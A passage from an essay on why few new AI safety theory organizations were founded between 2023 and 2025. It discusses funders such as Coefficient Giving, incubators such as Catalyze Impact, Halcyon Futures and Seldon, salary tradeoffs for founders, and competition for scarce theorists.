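Some readers doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. One, who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, so it was unclear why a larger funder with money to spare couldn't do the same.

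Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving gave several reasons why a good organization might have a funding gap. It might want other donors, or its next project might be worthwhile but less valuable than Coefficient Giving's other options. It might also have gained room to grow soon after its last grant, or be waiting for a review of its request. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and on creating organizations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

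Another reader estimated that the field had about 1,400 staff and 50 grantmakers, or 28 staff per grantmaker, which didn't sound to them like a shortage of grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the relevant number is how many people could be working in AI safety if someone funded them. Nobody knows that number, but it is the right one to use, because the 1,400 excludes people who never got a grant.

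None of the five organizations in the objection works mainly on a neglected direction. The exchange still matters for theorists, because if well-known groups can wait in a review queue, so can an unknown founder with an unfamiliar agenda.

Coefficient Giving's own examples of missing projects are also practical, including a scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning, technology for verifying agreements, and more independent auditors. A funder can write a fairly complete description of an auditing group before looking for someone to run it. In theoretical research, the agenda usually comes from the founder, and a description like "solve embedded agency" gives a recruit little to work with. A commenter with some incubator experience said that, in general, it is hard to convey a vision to someone else or to find a talented person who isn't already doing something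 equally good.

Recruiting a well-known mathematician may be easier. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute could increase the supply of theorists without the funder choosing their agenda, but the grant came in 2026, after the period covered here.

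Coefficient Giving has added talent scouts, pitch days and workshops to Project Tailwind, its public search for founders. The backgrounds it lists as useful include strong technical ability, machine learning research, security, auditing and experience of scaling organizations. A theorist could qualify, but the list seems aimed more at people who would build companies and institutions. Coefficient Giving's published examples give no sign that it looked for leaders in the five directions between 2023 and 2025 and failed to find them. Without such a failed search, the unspent money shows a shortage of founders in AI safety generally, not in theoretical research specifically.

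### What the incubators launched

Incubators help founders find colleagues, advice and money. Open calls for founders are a better test than a funder's own list of gaps, since theorists can propose whatever they like. In Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open*, the London incubator invited technical AI safety research organizations in general and offered to help applicants find a co-founder. That could have suited a theorist with no wish to manage. Catalyze Impact introduced 11 organizations from its first program, in the winter of 2024–25:

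| Main work | Organizations |
|---|---|
| AI control | Wiser Human, Luthien |
| Automating safety research | Lyra Research and a company that was still unnamed |
| Testing agents that run for days or weeks | Anchor Research |
| Hardware security | TamperSec |
| Emulating whole brains | Netholabs |
| Protecting people who report on AI companies | More Light |
| Fellowships for AI company staff | AI Leadership Collective |
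| Closest to the neglected directions | Live Theory, Aintelope |

Live Theory wants to use AI to adapt theories to each situation, because it thinks concepts like deception are hard to capture in a single fixed definition. Aintelope studies whether biological mechanisms of cooperation and social behavior could be used to align AI. Counting both would raise the number of new organizations in the five directions from three to five, though neither fits neatly into any one direction.

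Live Theory is also a poor example of missing founders. About four people were already giving the work much of their time, but it lacked money and was seeking between $100,000 and $500,000 to support them.

Other incubators leaned further toward products and institutions. Halcyon Futures matters most for the pattern in McAleese's list, because Kidd credits it with helping to launch the interpretability groups Goodfire and Transluce, two of the five largest new organizations there. Kidd also names AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists scalable oversight and the security of multi-agent systems among Halcyon's interests, both as technologies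 to build, but does not list agent foundations or value learning.

Seldon Lab runs a for-profit accelerator for AI security and assurance. Its first group of companies raised more than $10 million in total. The company says the six teams in its second group, which presented in April 2026, worked on cyber defense, AI control and ways to observe what AI systems do. A group that proves theorems would not fit such a program because it has nothing to sell.

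Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, offers three to six founding teams six months of office space, advice and introductions. Its example projects concern oversight of companies, testing, collective decisions and the economic effects of AI. Constellation expects most strong applications to propose something else, so theorists aren't excluded. It also says suitable people nearby and candid feedback are scarcer than money at this stage. Candid feedback may be especially hard for a theorist to find, because few people can give it.

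MATS started a track for founders in autumn 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them, and more money than people can use. Most of the track's mentors offer projects such as assurance companies, talent programs, forecasting tools and events on AI welfare.

The incubators' results could reflect a shortage of theoretical founders or the incubators' preference for other work. None of these programs has published a breakdown of its rejected applications by research direction, so it isn't clear how many theorists applied. Kidd also thinks that incubators arrived late. A theorist who wanted to found an organization in 2023 may have had no incubator to apply to.

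### What a founder gives up

Leading AI companies compete with new organizations for the same technical people. Seldon listed founders deciding to join AI labs among the likeliest reasons its second program could fail. Coefficient Giving thinks that many employees of the leading companies could do more good by starting their own projects.

Such a founder can lose a lot of salary. Suppose a company offers a researcher $600,000 a year and a new nonprofit can pay $200,000. A researcher who founds the nonprofit gives up $1.2 million over three years. A funder could cover this gap more easily, since raising the pay of five such leaders to the company level would cost an extra $2 million a year. If salary is all that keeps these researchers away, the field lacks willing funders as much as it lacks founders.

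Some people will work for much less. When MATS surveyed former scholars about its summer 2023 stipend of $40 an hour, 35% said they would have attended without a stipend. Rocket and colleagues note that the survey could not include people who had stayed away because of low pay. Accepting a low income for a few months at the start of a career is also much easier than giving up a senior salary for years.

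Theorists may face a different choice. AI companies employ few people to do theory, so a theorist who joins one will often have to change subjects. Universities compete more strongly for theorists than AI companies do. Few professors are likely to give up tenure, as Daniel Murfet did, for a group with 18 months of funding. Kidd's proposal to raise the status of founders would not make leaving a tenured job less risky.

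### Competition for the same few people

Few people founded groups in the neglected directions in 2023–2025, and those who did, such as Emmett Shear and Alex Altair, had little in common. Experienced theorists such as Geoffrey Irving and Abram Demski did not found anything. Only a few people could lead theoretical research, and most of them already had a place to do it.

Founding organizations is not rare among people who enter the field through training programs. By May 2026, MATS had 527 alumni and reported that 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. In August, MATS named Apollo Research and Resolution among the organizations its alumni had founded. Resolution's seven founders together had the abilities that are hard to find in one person.

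That success may make the next theory organization harder to found. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one thing keeping funders from spending their money, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. Its planned staff of 40 to 80 would be several times the 12 people at the active groups McAleese listed under agent foundations and theory. Many of them will be engineers or managers, but ARC and Simplex, another theory group, are also expanding.

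A theorist who joins Resolution instead of founding a group still contributes to the research direction, and with colleagues, computing power and a stable salary may get more done than as the head of a new five-person nonprofit. But having fewer new groups reduces variety, and a researcher whose agenda doesn't interest any of Resolution's directors still needs somewhere else to work. The obvious example is value learning, which is missing from Resolution's announced areas.

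Younger researchers may lose more, because Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship. It warns that this could reduce their opportunities just when new ideas are becoming more valuable. It has asked for suggestions, such as postdoc-like positions for young researchers with their own agendas.

The new MATS Residency offers something similar to people who already have a substantial body of work. It will take up to 30 residents a year, for 6 to 24 months each. One track gives a researcher two years to develop an independent agenda, and another helps people start a new agenda or an organization to pursue it. Two years is long enough for a theorist to find out whether an idea produces results before asking other people to leave their jobs to work on it.
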